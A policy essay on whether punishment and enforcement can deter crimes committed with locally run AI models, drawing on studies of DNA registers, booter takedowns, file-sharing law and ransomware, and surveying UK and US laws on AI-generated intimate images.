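Catching more people is also difficult. Faster responses to emergency calls don't seem to help, probably because most people call well after the offender has left. Police have traditionally solved most crimes by catching the offender at the scene or through an eyewitness, and neither is likely when someone uses a model alone at home. Bigger budgets may not help either. In *Does greater police funding help catch more murderers?*, Bjerk found no evidence that more funding led police to clear a larger share of homicides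 in about 50 of the largest American cities from 2007 to 2017.

Cook (2026), in *Unsolved Shootings*, argues that people who prefer prevention overlook what convictions can prevent. His main evidence for deterrence is mass arrests of gang members and programmes in which police warn a gang that any shooting will bring every available penalty on the whole group. These programmes have reduced violence even among gangs with a long history of it. He also describes a Boston project that raised the clearance rate by giving homicide investigators more staff, training and supervision, so extra resources can help if police spend them on investigation. But the gang programmes are weaker evidence about an anonymous person with a local model, because the police running them threaten people they already know by name.

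### The Danish DNA register

The closest offline comparison to tracing a person who misused a local model is DNA registration. A DNA register helps the police identify someone days or weeks after a crime from traces left at the scene, without putting more officers on the street. Anker, Doleac and Landersø measured how much being on the register deterred people in Denmark in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders* (2021).

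Before 2005, Danish police could add suspects' DNA profiles to the register only in grave cases such as murder, robbery and rape, and only if the profile was essential to the investigation. A reform in May 2005 let them register anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. It also covered possession of child sexual abuse images, although the maximum for that offence was one year. The share of charged men whose DNA entered the register rose from 4 per cent in May to almost 40 per cent in October.

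The study covered 66,911 charges against 38,674 men aged 18 to 30 with no more than ten earlier charges. It compared men charged in the two years before June 2005 with those charged in the two years after September, leaving out the summer because police were short-staffed and slow to apply the new rules. Men charged shortly before and shortly after the reform differed mainly in their chance of registration. The reform put only about 35 in every 100 men on the register, so the researchers scaled up the difference between the groups to find the effect of registration itself.

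Registration reduced the probability of a conviction for a new offence within a year by 6.5 percentage points from a baseline of 15.3 per cent, a fall of 42 per cent. After three years the reduction was 4.7 points from a baseline of 37.5 per cent, and was only marginally significant. In the first year, the probability fell by 71 per cent for first-time offenders and 30 per cent for those with earlier charges. The study found no effect on sexual offences, but it could easily have missed one because these made up less than 1 per cent of reoffending.

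Two checks support the result. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened in other years, the effect disappeared. Reported burglaries nationwide also fell by 5 to 10 per cent after the real reform, which suggests that crime fell and offenders had not just become better at hiding.

Convictions are an imperfect measure of whether a DNA register deters crime, because men on it may commit fewer crimes but the police also catch them more often when they do. Anker and colleagues separated the two effects by looking at how quickly the police brought charges. DNA analysis could take up to four weeks, so a charge within three weeks of a crime was unlikely to depend on a match in the register. They therefore attributed a fall in these quick charges to deterrence. In the first year, the probability of a conviction that began with a quick charge fell by 43 per cent. Convictions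 that began with slower charges hardly changed, because better detection offset the fall in crime.

The researchers estimate that registration made the police 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to identify an offender. Their elasticity uses a slightly larger rise in detection, calculated from the number of offences over three years. Without registration, the average man would have committed about 1.63 offences over those three years. Registration prevented about 0.52 of these, or 32 per cent. It also led the police to solve about 0.077 more offences per man, or 4.7 per cent of the 1.63. The police already cleared 39.9 per cent of reported offences, excluding minor ones such as bicycle theft that they almost never solve, so detection rose by about 12 per cent in relative terms. Dividing the 32 per cent fall in crime by the 12 per cent rise in detection gives an elasticity of crime with respect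 to detection of −2.7.

That estimate assumes that registration deterred quickly solved crimes as much as slowly solved ones. If the two effects differed by 20 per cent, the elasticity would be about −2.4 or −2.9, depending on which effect was larger.

The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to other people. Everyone in the study had already faced a criminal charge, and the police had taken their DNA, so they had a personal reason to expect detection. People who misuse a local model may have no record, and the researchers warn against applying their estimates to the full population. They also note that it is extremely difficult to avoid leaving DNA at a crime scene. Someone who runs a model offline and shares nothing can probably avoid digital traces more easily, so an offender might respond to better digital tracing by taking more care instead of stopping.

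### Why the elasticities differ

The table shows the estimated percentage change in crime or reoffending when each quantity rises by 1 per cent.

| What rises by 1 per cent | Estimated change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective sentence, California's three strikes | −0.12% | Roodman, from Helland and Tabarrok |
| Suspended sentence, Italian pardon | −0.74% | Drago, Galbiati and Vertova |
| Police officers, American cities | −0.67% for murder, −0.56% for robbery, −0.23% for burglary | Chalfin and McCrary |
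| Probability of detection, Danish register | −2.7% | Anker and colleagues |

The last two rows estimate different things, so they do not conflict. A police elasticity measures the effect of a city hiring 1 per cent more officers, while the Danish elasticity measures the effect of offenders facing a detection probability that is 1 per cent higher. Anker and colleagues expect the second to be larger, because 1 per cent more officers will usually raise the chance of detection by less than 1 per cent.

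It is unclear whether hiring more police raises detection. *Crime, Apprehension and Clearance Rates*, a study of Canadian provinces, describes the relationship between police numbers and clearance rates as "murky at best". The two figures would imply that 1 per cent more officers raises the detection of robbery by about 0.2 per cent if officers deterred crime only by catching more offenders, and if robbers responded to detection as strongly as the Danish men did. That calculation is unreliable because officers also deter people by being present, and their arrests keep some offenders in prison.

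The Danish figure is therefore the relevant one for estimating what better tracing of offenders might achieve, but it does not include the cost of tracing. It comes from a fairly small change in detection, starting from a clearance rate near 40 per cent, and there is no good evidence that the same elasticity would hold where police catch only 1 per cent of offenders.

### The case for severity

Some critics blame faulty statistical models for the weak results on severity. Mendes and McDonald, in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, point out that expected punishment is the chance of arrest times the chance of conviction times the length of the sentence, but many studies add the three effects together. In such a model, long sentences can deter crime even where nobody is arrested.

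Mendes and McDonald surveyed 39 analyses from 33 published studies. Those that added the effects of certainty and severity almost never found that severity mattered, while those that multiplied them usually did. This explanation fitted 28 of the 39 analyses. It is fair to criticize the older literature for adding the effects. It is also hard to see how certainty could deter anybody if the punishment were trivial.

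But multiplying doesn't solve the other problems with these studies. The simplest version of the formula that Mendes and McDonald recommend explains the crime rate using total time served divided by the number of offences, so the number of offences appears on both sides of the equation. If police record too many offences one year, the crime rate goes up and the expected punishment goes down, so severity seems to deter crime even if nobody has changed their behaviour. The studies of Florida's 18-year-olds and of Project Exile avoid this problem by comparing groups that faced different penalties, and they found little or no deterrent effect.

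Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, agree that researchers should study certainty, severity and speed together, but they draw a different lesson for policy. When certainty is low, severity might have hardly any effect, and a government may do better to raise certainty. They also think it is still unclear, after decades of research, under what conditions legal punishment deters. Their caution is reasonable, since nearly all the evidence comes from a few countries and from ordinary offline crime. The evidence gives little support for relying on longer sentences where police rarely identify offenders.

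### Perceived risk

People respond to the risk they believe they face, which can be very different from the real one. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reviews studies that ask people about these beliefs. He finds that the perceived certainty of punishment matters most, followed by its speed and then its severity. The effects are usually weak. In one study, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. Tyler thinks people's belief in the legitimacy of the law has more influence on whether they obey it.

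Publicity can temporarily make a small risk of being caught seem large. Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967 made it a crime to drive with more than a set level of alcohol in the blood. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell noticeably but soon began to rise again. H. Laurence Ross, who studied such laws in several countries, suggested that publicity had led drivers to overestimate their chance of being caught, and that they gradually learned it was lower. In 1970, British police gave only one breath test for every two million vehicle miles. A few widely reported convictions for AI misuse might have a similar short-lived effect.

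People also learn about the risk of punishment from getting away with an offence and from seeing others get away with it, as Mears and Stafford emphasise. Someone who has used a local model to make illegal images for a year without consequences has good reason to think the risk is low. An arrest raises that estimate only for the person arrested and those who hear about it.

Tyler also cites a suggestion by the criminologist Raymond Paternoster that a risk below about 30 per cent has little or no effect on behaviour. Unlike the threshold in Becker's calculation, this figure doesn't depend on what the offender stands to gain or lose. It can't be a sharp cutoff for the actual clearance rate, because burglary falls when American cities hire more officers, even though police clear only about 14 per cent of burglaries. Still, many people might ignore a risk of 1 or 2 per cent, in which case doubling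 it would achieve less than the Danish elasticity implies.

Beliefs about risk also matter more for some crimes than for others. Tyler finds that deterrence works for crimes people commit for money, such as burglary, but not for expressive crimes or crimes committed in the heat of the moment. On that evidence, a real rise in the chance of capture should deter fraudsters more than people who make sexual images of a former partner in anger.

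## What arrests and takedowns have done to online crime

The closest precedents for misusing a local model are offences that people commit from home with a cheap tool: paying a website to knock somebody's computer off the internet, sharing copyrighted files, extorting money with ransomware, and breaking into poorly protected computers. Researchers have studied what happened when police, courts and companies tried to stop each of these.

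### Attacks for hire

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites known as booters sell these attacks to anyone, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Customers need almost no technical skill, and some are teenagers who want to disrupt a school's online exam or throw an opponent out of a game. Running a booter and buying an attack are both illegal in most countries, but the operators whom researchers questioned in 2014 weren't worried about the police.

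In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured what happened once police began to act. Many booters send small requests to badly configured servers and fake the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The researchers had five years of records from decoy servers that looked easy to exploit this way. The decoys recorded the victim and time of each attack, but not who ordered it.

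The researchers modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for seasonal patterns and a rising trend, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction. They found five such periods, each of which followed a known event.

| Event | Estimated fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
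| A British court sentences a man for his part in the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| An American court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

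The longest fall in attacks came after HackForums, a large, privately owned English-language forum, removed its booter section following a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent. Customers had used the section to find and compare booters. But police in several countries arrested 34 booter users that December, while attacks were still low, so the removal may not explain the whole fall.

Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from court cases. Attacks fell for three weeks after the vDOS defendant received a suspended sentence. They did not fall significantly after April 2017, when the man who ran Titanium Stresser, a service reportedly used for 1.7 million attacks, received 24 months. The effect of the Mirai sentence is hard to isolate because other events may have been disrupting the market at the time. These cases do not suggest that harsher sentences deterred more people,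 which matches the evidence on offline crime.

Because the researchers started from falls in the data and then looked for events that might explain them, some of the matches could be coincidences. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States, Germany and Poland but not clearly in Russia, where offenders had less reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 per cent, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

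In December 2022 police tried again on a larger scale. The FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then in business, and American and British police arrested seven people. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked the effects using four sources of attack data and a log of visits to the seized domains, which police had redirected to a page the researchers hosted.

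After police shut down 48 booters, which are websites that sell DDoS attacks, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most used almost the same web address as before. The new sites drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the old ones. DDoS attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent but recovered within about six weeks. In May 2023 police seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already shut once. All 11 returned, typically within two days, and attacks did not clearly fall.

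Even the six-week effect may be partly seasonal. In two of the four datasets, attacks also fell significantly at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound.

Attacks recovered while visits to the booters that came back stayed low, so customers had probably gone elsewhere. New small sites appeared, and both operations left standing the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported on their own sites. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited seized domains visited more than one of them, which suggests that many customers already knew of an alternative.

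The operations had some lasting effects. Almost half of the booters seized in the first wave never returned, and one operator wrote on Telegram that the income was too risky. Forum users became less likely to describe booting as legal and more likely to expect arrest.

Customers made little effort to hide. Only about 2 per cent of visits to the seized domains came through a public proxy or similar service, and none came through Tor, a network that conceals users' addresses. Police could probably have identified many of these customers, but they tend to pursue operators instead because they believe most users are minors. The booter studies therefore measure what happens when police disrupt supply and occasionally warn or arrest a customer, and can't show what would happen if police routinely punished customers.

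Police can seize a booter's website, but a person with a model on their own disk can keep using it after its supplier shuts down. The booter takedowns are a better guide to what would happen if police shut websites that charge to turn photographs into fake nudes. Such sites would probably lose many casual customers and return within days. Determined customers could also install a free image model and make the images themselves, an option booter customers lacked.

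### Warnings in search results

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters. The adverts were aimed at young users and warned that DDoS attacks are illegal. They cost only a few thousand pounds.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, reasoning that most attackers choose victims in their own country. The countries share a language and many online communities, and attacks on both had grown during 2017. While the adverts ran, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 to about zero, and the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Growth in Britain resumed a couple of months after the campaign ended.

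They doubt that the adverts worked by making people weigh the risk of punishment. Booter users had told each other that the attacks were harmless and more or less legal, and the adverts contradicted this just as newcomers were looking for their first booter. On this account, the adverts slowed the arrival of new users but had little effect on existing ones.

Later campaigns did not clearly repeat the British result. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns that police ran in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022. It used the same kind of decoy data to compare each country with similar European countries that had no adverts. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36 per cent during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30 per cent during one Dutch campaign.

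This is fairly weak evidence that adverts fail. Each comparison involved only four or five countries, and the number of attacks varies so much that even an estimated fall of 27 per cent in Denmark was not statistically significant. The decoys also recorded where the victims were, while the adverts targeted people by where they were searching from. In leaked records from one booter, customers in the Netherlands ordered only 48 per cent of the attacks on Dutch targets, so a Dutch campaign could affect at most about half of the attacks the researchers counted.

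Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest another reason for the different results. During the British campaign, the NCA was also visiting suspected users at home and inviting them to workshops. British police had already made about 50 such visits in 2015, to people who had registered with a booter called LizardStresser. Young people who saw the adverts may have known somebody the police had visited, which would have made the warning more believable.

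Police could use the same method against AI misuse, because many people who want to make a fake nude probably begin by searching for a tool. An advert might deter a teenager who doesn't know that making the image is a crime, but someone who already has the model has no reason to search and won't see it.

The NCA also set up websites that looked like booters. People who tried to register saw a warning, and officers visited a few of them in person. Vu and colleagues counted about 7,000 visits to these decoys in the two months around the 2022 seizures, but interest faded within about a week of its peak. The NCA revealed the scheme in March 2023, and forum users then warned each other that any new booter might be a police trap. Police could probably create similar doubts about paid image or fraud services. That would be harder with a well-known open model, since users can check that their copy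 matches the one its developer published.

### File sharing

Illegal music sharing is a clear example of a capability that nobody could withdraw. American courts shut down Napster, the first big service, in 2001, but users moved to networks with no central company. By then the software and the songs were on millions of home computers, and record companies began pursuing users.

From 2003 to 2008 the American recording industry sued about 35,000 people. Most settled for a few thousand dollars, but a jury ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset, who went to trial, to pay $1.92 million for sharing 24 songs, an award the courts later cut to $222,000. Tens of millions of Americans were sharing files, so the chance of being sued over those five years was well below 1 per cent. Sudip Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked more than 2,000 file sharers during the first legal threats and found that people shared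 less, although music remained easy to find on the networks. Becker's model recommends roughly this approach of rare, very large penalties when detection is expensive, but the lawsuits did not end file sharing.

France tried many small penalties instead. Under a 2009 law, a new agency called Hadopi emailed people whose internet connection had been used to share files illegally, and sent a registered letter if it happened again. A third detection could lead to a fine and a temporary loss of internet access. Brett Danaher and colleagues compared French iTunes sales with those in other European countries, and estimated that awareness of the law raised song sales by 22.5 per cent and album sales by 25 per cent. Sales began to rise before the agency sent its first warning. Michael Arnold and colleagues surveyed French internet users and found no sign that the law had reduced illegal sharing. The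 two results are hard to reconcile unless the law led some people to buy music without giving up piracy. French courts ordered only one disconnection, for 15 days, and the government abolished that penalty in 2013.

Sweden's law offers the best evidence of how long such an effect lasts. From 1 April 2009, it allowed copyright holders to obtain the personal details of people they suspected of illegal sharing (TorrentFreak, 2014). The penalty stayed much the same, but the risk of being identified rose immediately. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had no such change. In the first six months, internet traffic fell by 16 per cent and music sales rose by 36 per cent.

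The traffic figure is an indirect measure, since nobody could count illegal downloads. Music sales rose as traffic fell, which makes it more likely that people were sharing fewer files. After six months both effects had almost disappeared, probably because copyright holders rarely used the law. Swedes seem to have overestimated the risk at first and then corrected their estimate, much as British drivers did after the 1967 drink-driving law.

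File sharing was easier to detect than most misuse of a local model will be. People who shared songs revealed their computers' internet addresses to others in the network, so a record company could join and record the addresses. A person who generates an image at home reveals nothing until they send it. Fraud and harassment are closer to file sharing because they involve contact with other people.

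People who gave up illegal music could also switch to legal streaming services, which soon offered nearly the same songs for free or a small fee. This may have reduced piracy more than any lawsuit did. But there is no legal substitute for a sexual image of a real person who hasn't agreed to it.

### Ransomware after LockBit

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attacker demands money to unlock them. Many attackers also steal the files and threaten to publish them. LockBit, the most active ransomware group for some years, supplied its software to partners who broke into companies and shared the ransom with the group. In February 2024 the NCA, the FBI and other agencies seized LockBit's website and servers in Operation Cronos. In May they named a Russian man as its leader, but they could not arrest him.

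LockBit was back online within a week of the Cronos takedown, but its income did not recover. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that ransoms paid to LockBit fell by 79 per cent between the first and second halves of 2024. Ransoms paid to all groups fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to $892 million in 2024. Cronos was not the only cause of that overall fall, because another large group, BlackCat, vanished with its partners' money in the same spring. Some partners of both groups moved to a new group, RansomHub.

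The 2025 figures probably don't show a further success, because ransoms didn't fall on a like-for-like comparison. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, Chainalysis had traced about $820 million in ransoms for 2025, 8 per cent less than the total for 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* calls this the second yearly fall in a row. But Chainalysis always finds more payments after its first count. Its first count for 2024 was $813 million, slightly less than its first count for 2025, and it expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million.

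Meanwhile the number of attacks that groups claimed rose by 50 per cent, to the highest total on record. Groups can exaggerate these claims, but exaggeration alone is hard to accept as the explanation for such a large rise. If total payments were flat, the average claimed attack earned about a third less than in 2024. The share of victims who paid fell to 28 per cent, the lowest on record, although those who did pay paid more. Attackers seem to have responded to lower returns by attacking more often.

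Ransomware is therefore an example of an offence that has become less profitable while the offenders stay free. In Becker's model, victims who refuse to pay reduce the gain from an attack, which can deter attackers whom the police cannot arrest. This deterrent works only if attacks also take effort. If automation makes each attempt nearly effortless, an attacker who earns a third less per attempt can make 50% more attempts and earn the same total. AI models that carry out intrusions would reduce the effort each attempt takes.

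Refusing to pay can also make other AI-assisted crimes less profitable, including blackmail with fake sexual images, but it doesn't stop people from making such images to humiliate someone. Police could target LockBit's reputation because a ransomware group needs its partners to trust that it will pay them and its victims to believe that it will unlock their files. They can't do the same to someone running a model alone, who has no partners to frighten away.

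### Warnings to intruders

If a warning alone could stop people, governments could deter misuse without catching many offenders. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* by connecting decoy computers to an American university's network and waiting for people to break in. Randomly selected computers then displayed a message that the system was monitored and that unauthorised users could face criminal penalties. The researchers recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in the first experiment and 3,768 on 502 in the second.

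The warning banner shortened intruders' visits, but it did not make them leave at once or come back less often. Maimon and colleagues took the shorter visits as evidence that the threat made offenders more cautious.

Follow-up studies gave inconsistent results. In one, the banner had no significant effect on whether intruders looked through files or changed who could open them, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*. *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment outside the United States in which a moral appeal reduced intruders' activity and a threat of legal action increased it.

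The likely explanation is that most of the intruders were bots. Moneva and Leukfeldt note that critics faulted the banner experiments for not separating humans from bots. Another team later repeated the original experiment on the same university network for a year and added a third group of computers, which displayed meaningless Latin text of the same length as the warning. Neither text shortened the visits. Most of the intruders were automated scripts, and many of these used a type of connection that displays no message. When the team added a puzzle that only humans could solve, it found far fewer human intruders than earlier researchers had assumed.

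The banner experiments therefore reveal little about how people respond to threats, but they do show that automation can keep warnings from deterring offenders. Someone who leaves a model running overnight to break into computers may never see the warnings.

Warnings can work when people do see them. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite an experiment in which some warning messages halved visits to a website that advertised barely legal pornography. Visiting such a site is closer to making illegal sexual images than a break-in is, though the visitors were probably less committed than professional criminals. An image model's developer could build in a similar message, but anyone who downloaded the model could remove it, so search engines and download sites are better places for the warning.

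### How long the effects lasted

Enforcement against online crime usually had some effect, but the effect rarely lasted. Attacks recovered about six weeks after the 2022 booter seizures, and Swedish file sharing after about six months. Collier and colleagues cite similar findings from drug markets on hidden websites. Operation Onymous, a large police action against those markets, reduced the number of active dealers for about two months but had no visible long-term effect on trade. In another study of such markets, sales rose after reports of a heavy sentence.

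The second booter operation, less than five months after the first, had no clear effect. By then the less committed operators had left, and those who remained had learned to buy a new domain quickly. Repeating operations might therefore not keep offending low. Even if each wave of seizures worked for six weeks, police would need eight or nine waves a year. Vu and colleagues still think continual pressure is worthwhile, because it could turn a service that any teenager can buy into an activity for a few skilled people. Fully diffused AI works against this strategy because users can rely on the model's skill instead of their own.

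When one route was closed, often only some people moved to another. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of vDOS's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin. People who buy an attack on impulse may not want it enough to learn a new way of paying. Similar small obstacles could also discourage casual misuse of AI, but only if people meet them before installing a model.

The evidence that warnings work without punishment is weak. The British adverts ran alongside home visits, and French music sales rose when people expected a penalty that almost nobody received. The Swedish case suggests people eventually notice when nothing happens to those who ignore the law. A warning may reduce offending for some months, but police have to bring enough cases in that time to make it believable.

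A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate resembles a booter customer. Both are young, unskilled and careless about hiding, and may not think of the act as a crime. Warnings, police visits and obstacles to finding the tool are most likely to work on such people. Professional fraudsters are more like LockBit's partners, who could move to another group and carry on. A temporary fall in offending still helps in both cases because it spares some victims, but it helps much less against an attempt at mass harm, where the attacker can wait and needs to succeed only once.

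## Which acts and which people the new laws punish

The threat of punishment can deter only acts that are offences. Fraud, computer intrusion and making biological weapons were crimes long before AI could help with them, and they remain crimes if the offender uses a local model. But many laws on sexual images were written for images made with cameras. In England, making a fake nude of an adult became a crime only in February 2026. In the United States, it is still not a federal crime if the maker keeps the image private. Legislators have therefore created new offences for sexual images, but have mostly proposed heavier penalties for fraud. They have also placed duties on companies whose services offenders need.

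### What each country punishes

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) compares the law of England and Wales with that of the United States. It distinguishes five acts: creating an image, possessing it, distributing it, making or supplying a tool for creating such images, and producing instructions. The table shows which of these are offences when AI made the image.

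| Act | Children, England and Wales | Children, US federal law | Adults, England and Wales | Adults, US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating an image | Yes | Within limits | Yes | No |
| Possessing an image | Yes | Within limits | No | No |
| Distributing an image | Yes | Within limits | Yes | Yes |
| Making or supplying a tool | Passed, but not in force by August 2026 | No | Yes | No |
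| Instructions | Yes | No | No | No |

Sexual images of children can be illegal in England even if they show no real child. A 1978 statute covers realistic images, including those made with AI, and a 2009 statute covers cartoons and other unrealistic ones. Possessing a manual on how to abuse children has been an offence since 2015. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the new Act extends this offence to AI-generated images.

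An image of an adult counts only if it shows a real, identifiable person who has not consented. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made it an offence to create or request such an image. According to DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026), the request is a crime even if nobody produces the image. Parliament passed the Act in the summer of 2025, but the offence took effect only on 6 February 2026. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) attributes the timing to the controversy over Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, which people had used to make sexualised edits of photographs.

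Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers a generator of fake intimate images has faced up to three years in prison since 29 June 2026. The offence covers a tool if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was for making such images. The accused has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it without the consent of the person shown. For generators of child abuse images, the Act sets a maximum of five years and also punishes possessing such a generator, but this part had not come into force by August.

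Both offences cover programs, electronic files and services, so they can apply to a file of model weights. Many people who make these images use LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust a general image model. A user can train one on a home computer from a few photographs and share it separately. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found 35,000 model variants on public hosting sites that could produce non-consensual images of people. Under the 2026 Act, somebody who trains a LoRA to produce nudes of a classmate has probably committed an offence before making any images.

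Offences this broad also put well-meaning people at risk of prosecution. A researcher who tests whether a model can produce child abuse images may commit a crime if it does. The 2026 Act lets the government authorise approved organisations to run such tests, but Mai and colleagues report that the scheme is not yet operating. The United States has no equivalent.

### The American limits

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including those made with AI. The act does not cover making or possessing them. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue people who knowingly produce such images, as well as those who distribute them. The Senate passed it in January 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), but it had not become law by August.

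The constitutional protection of speech limits which sexual images of children Congress can ban. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that only appeared to show children. Earlier rulings had allowed bans on child pornography because making it abuses a child, and the Court reasoned that making a wholly artificial image involves no such abuse. The government argued that artificial images would make it harder to prosecute people for real ones, but the Court replied that the state may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

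The ruling still allowed punishment for images that are obscene or that show an identifiable real child. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which covers obscene artificial images. To find an image obscene, a jury must decide that it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, is patently offensive, and lacks serious value. As Mai and colleagues point out, nobody can settle those questions from the image alone. This makes conviction less certain than in England, where prosecutors need not prove obscenity.

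The law may also treat making an image differently from keeping it at home. In 2024, federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using the open image model Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children. The following year a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, because the Supreme Court had held in 1969 that people may keep obscene material in their own homes. He let the charges of producing and distributing them stand, and the government appealed the dismissal.

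### Intent, design and function

Several American states have gone further than Congress and banned certain tools. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child abuse images or non-consensual intimate images. Tennessee punishes anyone who knowingly makes, distributes or possesses a tool designed for creating child abuse images. Minnesota bans operators of websites, software and other services from letting users alter a photograph of an identifiable person to make them appear undressed.

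Suppose a company sells a general photo editor that will also undress people in photos on request. In Texas, the company can cite its other customers to deny that abuse was its sole intent. The Tennessee law probably wouldn't apply either, since the company designed the editor for ordinary photographs. Minnesota's law could apply, because it depends on what the service does for its users. An add-on trained on child abuse images would be much easier to prosecute in Texas and Tennessee, if prosecutors can prove its purpose.

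Minnesota's test suits commercial services better than local models. The law exempts services that require the "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill" by a human. Someone who installs an open model, finds an add-on and adjusts the settings may be using such skill, though it is less clear that clicking through a ready-made installer counts. The law also applies only to those who provide a service, so it doesn't cover a person who runs a model just for themselves.

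The English test for adult images falls between these approaches. Mai and colleagues describe English law as based on intent, like the Texas law, but a maker's private intention isn't decisive if a reasonable person would see the product as a nudifier. This makes it harder for a seller to escape liability by adding a disclaimer.

### Creating images on a private machine

A person who makes an image with a downloaded model and keeps it needs nobody else's help, and the victim may never find out. Someone else usually learns of the other acts. A person who shares an image has recipients and often uses a platform that keeps records, a person who sells a tool has to advertise it, and a person who requests an image from a service leaves the request with its operator.

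The developer can't fill the gap. Mai and colleagues note that developers of open models can ask for contact details before a download, but this records only who obtained the file. Some models put a hidden watermark in their images, which can link a circulating image to a model but can't expose an image that never leaves the disk. If police have already seized the computer, the watermark can help show that the owner made the images rather than downloaded them.

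The English creation offence therefore does little to raise the chance of being caught. It mainly lets prosecutors charge people whose images come to light in other ways, without proving that they shared them. It may also deter some people once they learn the act is illegal, as the British adverts about DDoS attacks seem to have done.

People disagree about whether private creation should be a crime. The American approach punishes the act that exposes the victim and leaves private files alone, which limits the state's reasons to search people's computers. Supporters of the English approach argue that the victim never agreed to the image, and that once it exists it can leak or be used for blackmail. If deterrence were the only consideration, the offence would be worth having mainly because it is easy to enact, and it would be unlikely to stop many committed offenders.

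### Longer sentences for using AI

Existing laws on fraud and intrusion have fewer gaps for new laws to fill. England's Fraud Act 2006 already punishes possessing or supplying articles for use in fraud, including computer programs and data. American law allows up to 20 years in prison for wire fraud, which covers most online scams. Legislators who want to respond to AI have therefore turned to harsher penalties.

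In February 2024 Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco, the second-ranking official in the US Justice Department, said prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences for offences that AI had made significantly more dangerous (*Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*). She compared AI to a firearm, which can make a crime more dangerous and so brings a longer sentence, and said the policy would "exert deterrence". The following month she applied it to white-collar crime and added that the department would consider how well companies managed AI risk, according to Mintz's *DOJ Deputy Chief Announces “Stiffer Sentences” for AI-Related White-Collar Crime* (2024).

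The department also asked the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines for federal judges, to consider a sentence increase specific to AI. According to White & Case's *DOJ recommends AI-specific sentencing enhancement*, the increase would have gone into Chapter 3 of the guidelines, which covers adjustments for many kinds of crime. The request has not led to a rule. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) lists five priorities, none of which mentions AI. Monaco left office in January 2025, and the department's website now marks her speech as archived and possibly outdated.

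The Department of Justice has set up a National Fraud Enforcement Division. Ropes & Gray's *DOJ's New National Fraud Enforcement Division Signals Where It Will Focus* (2026) reports that the division's first memorandum emphasises proactive detection based on intelligence. The evidence on offline crime supports that approach more than it supports longer sentences.

Researchers have studied whether longer sentences deter gun crime, the comparison Monaco drew. David Abrams's estimate implied that a 10 per cent longer sentence reduces gun robberies by about 1 per cent, and Roodman doubted even that. A two-level increase, common in the federal guidelines, lengthens a sentence by roughly a quarter. If AI-assisted crime responded in the same way, it would fall by about 2.5 per cent. An extra penalty for carrying a gun can also persuade a robber to leave the gun at home. A fraudster who can't write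 a convincing message without AI can't give up the tool and still commit the fraud, so the extra penalty is just a longer sentence for fraud.

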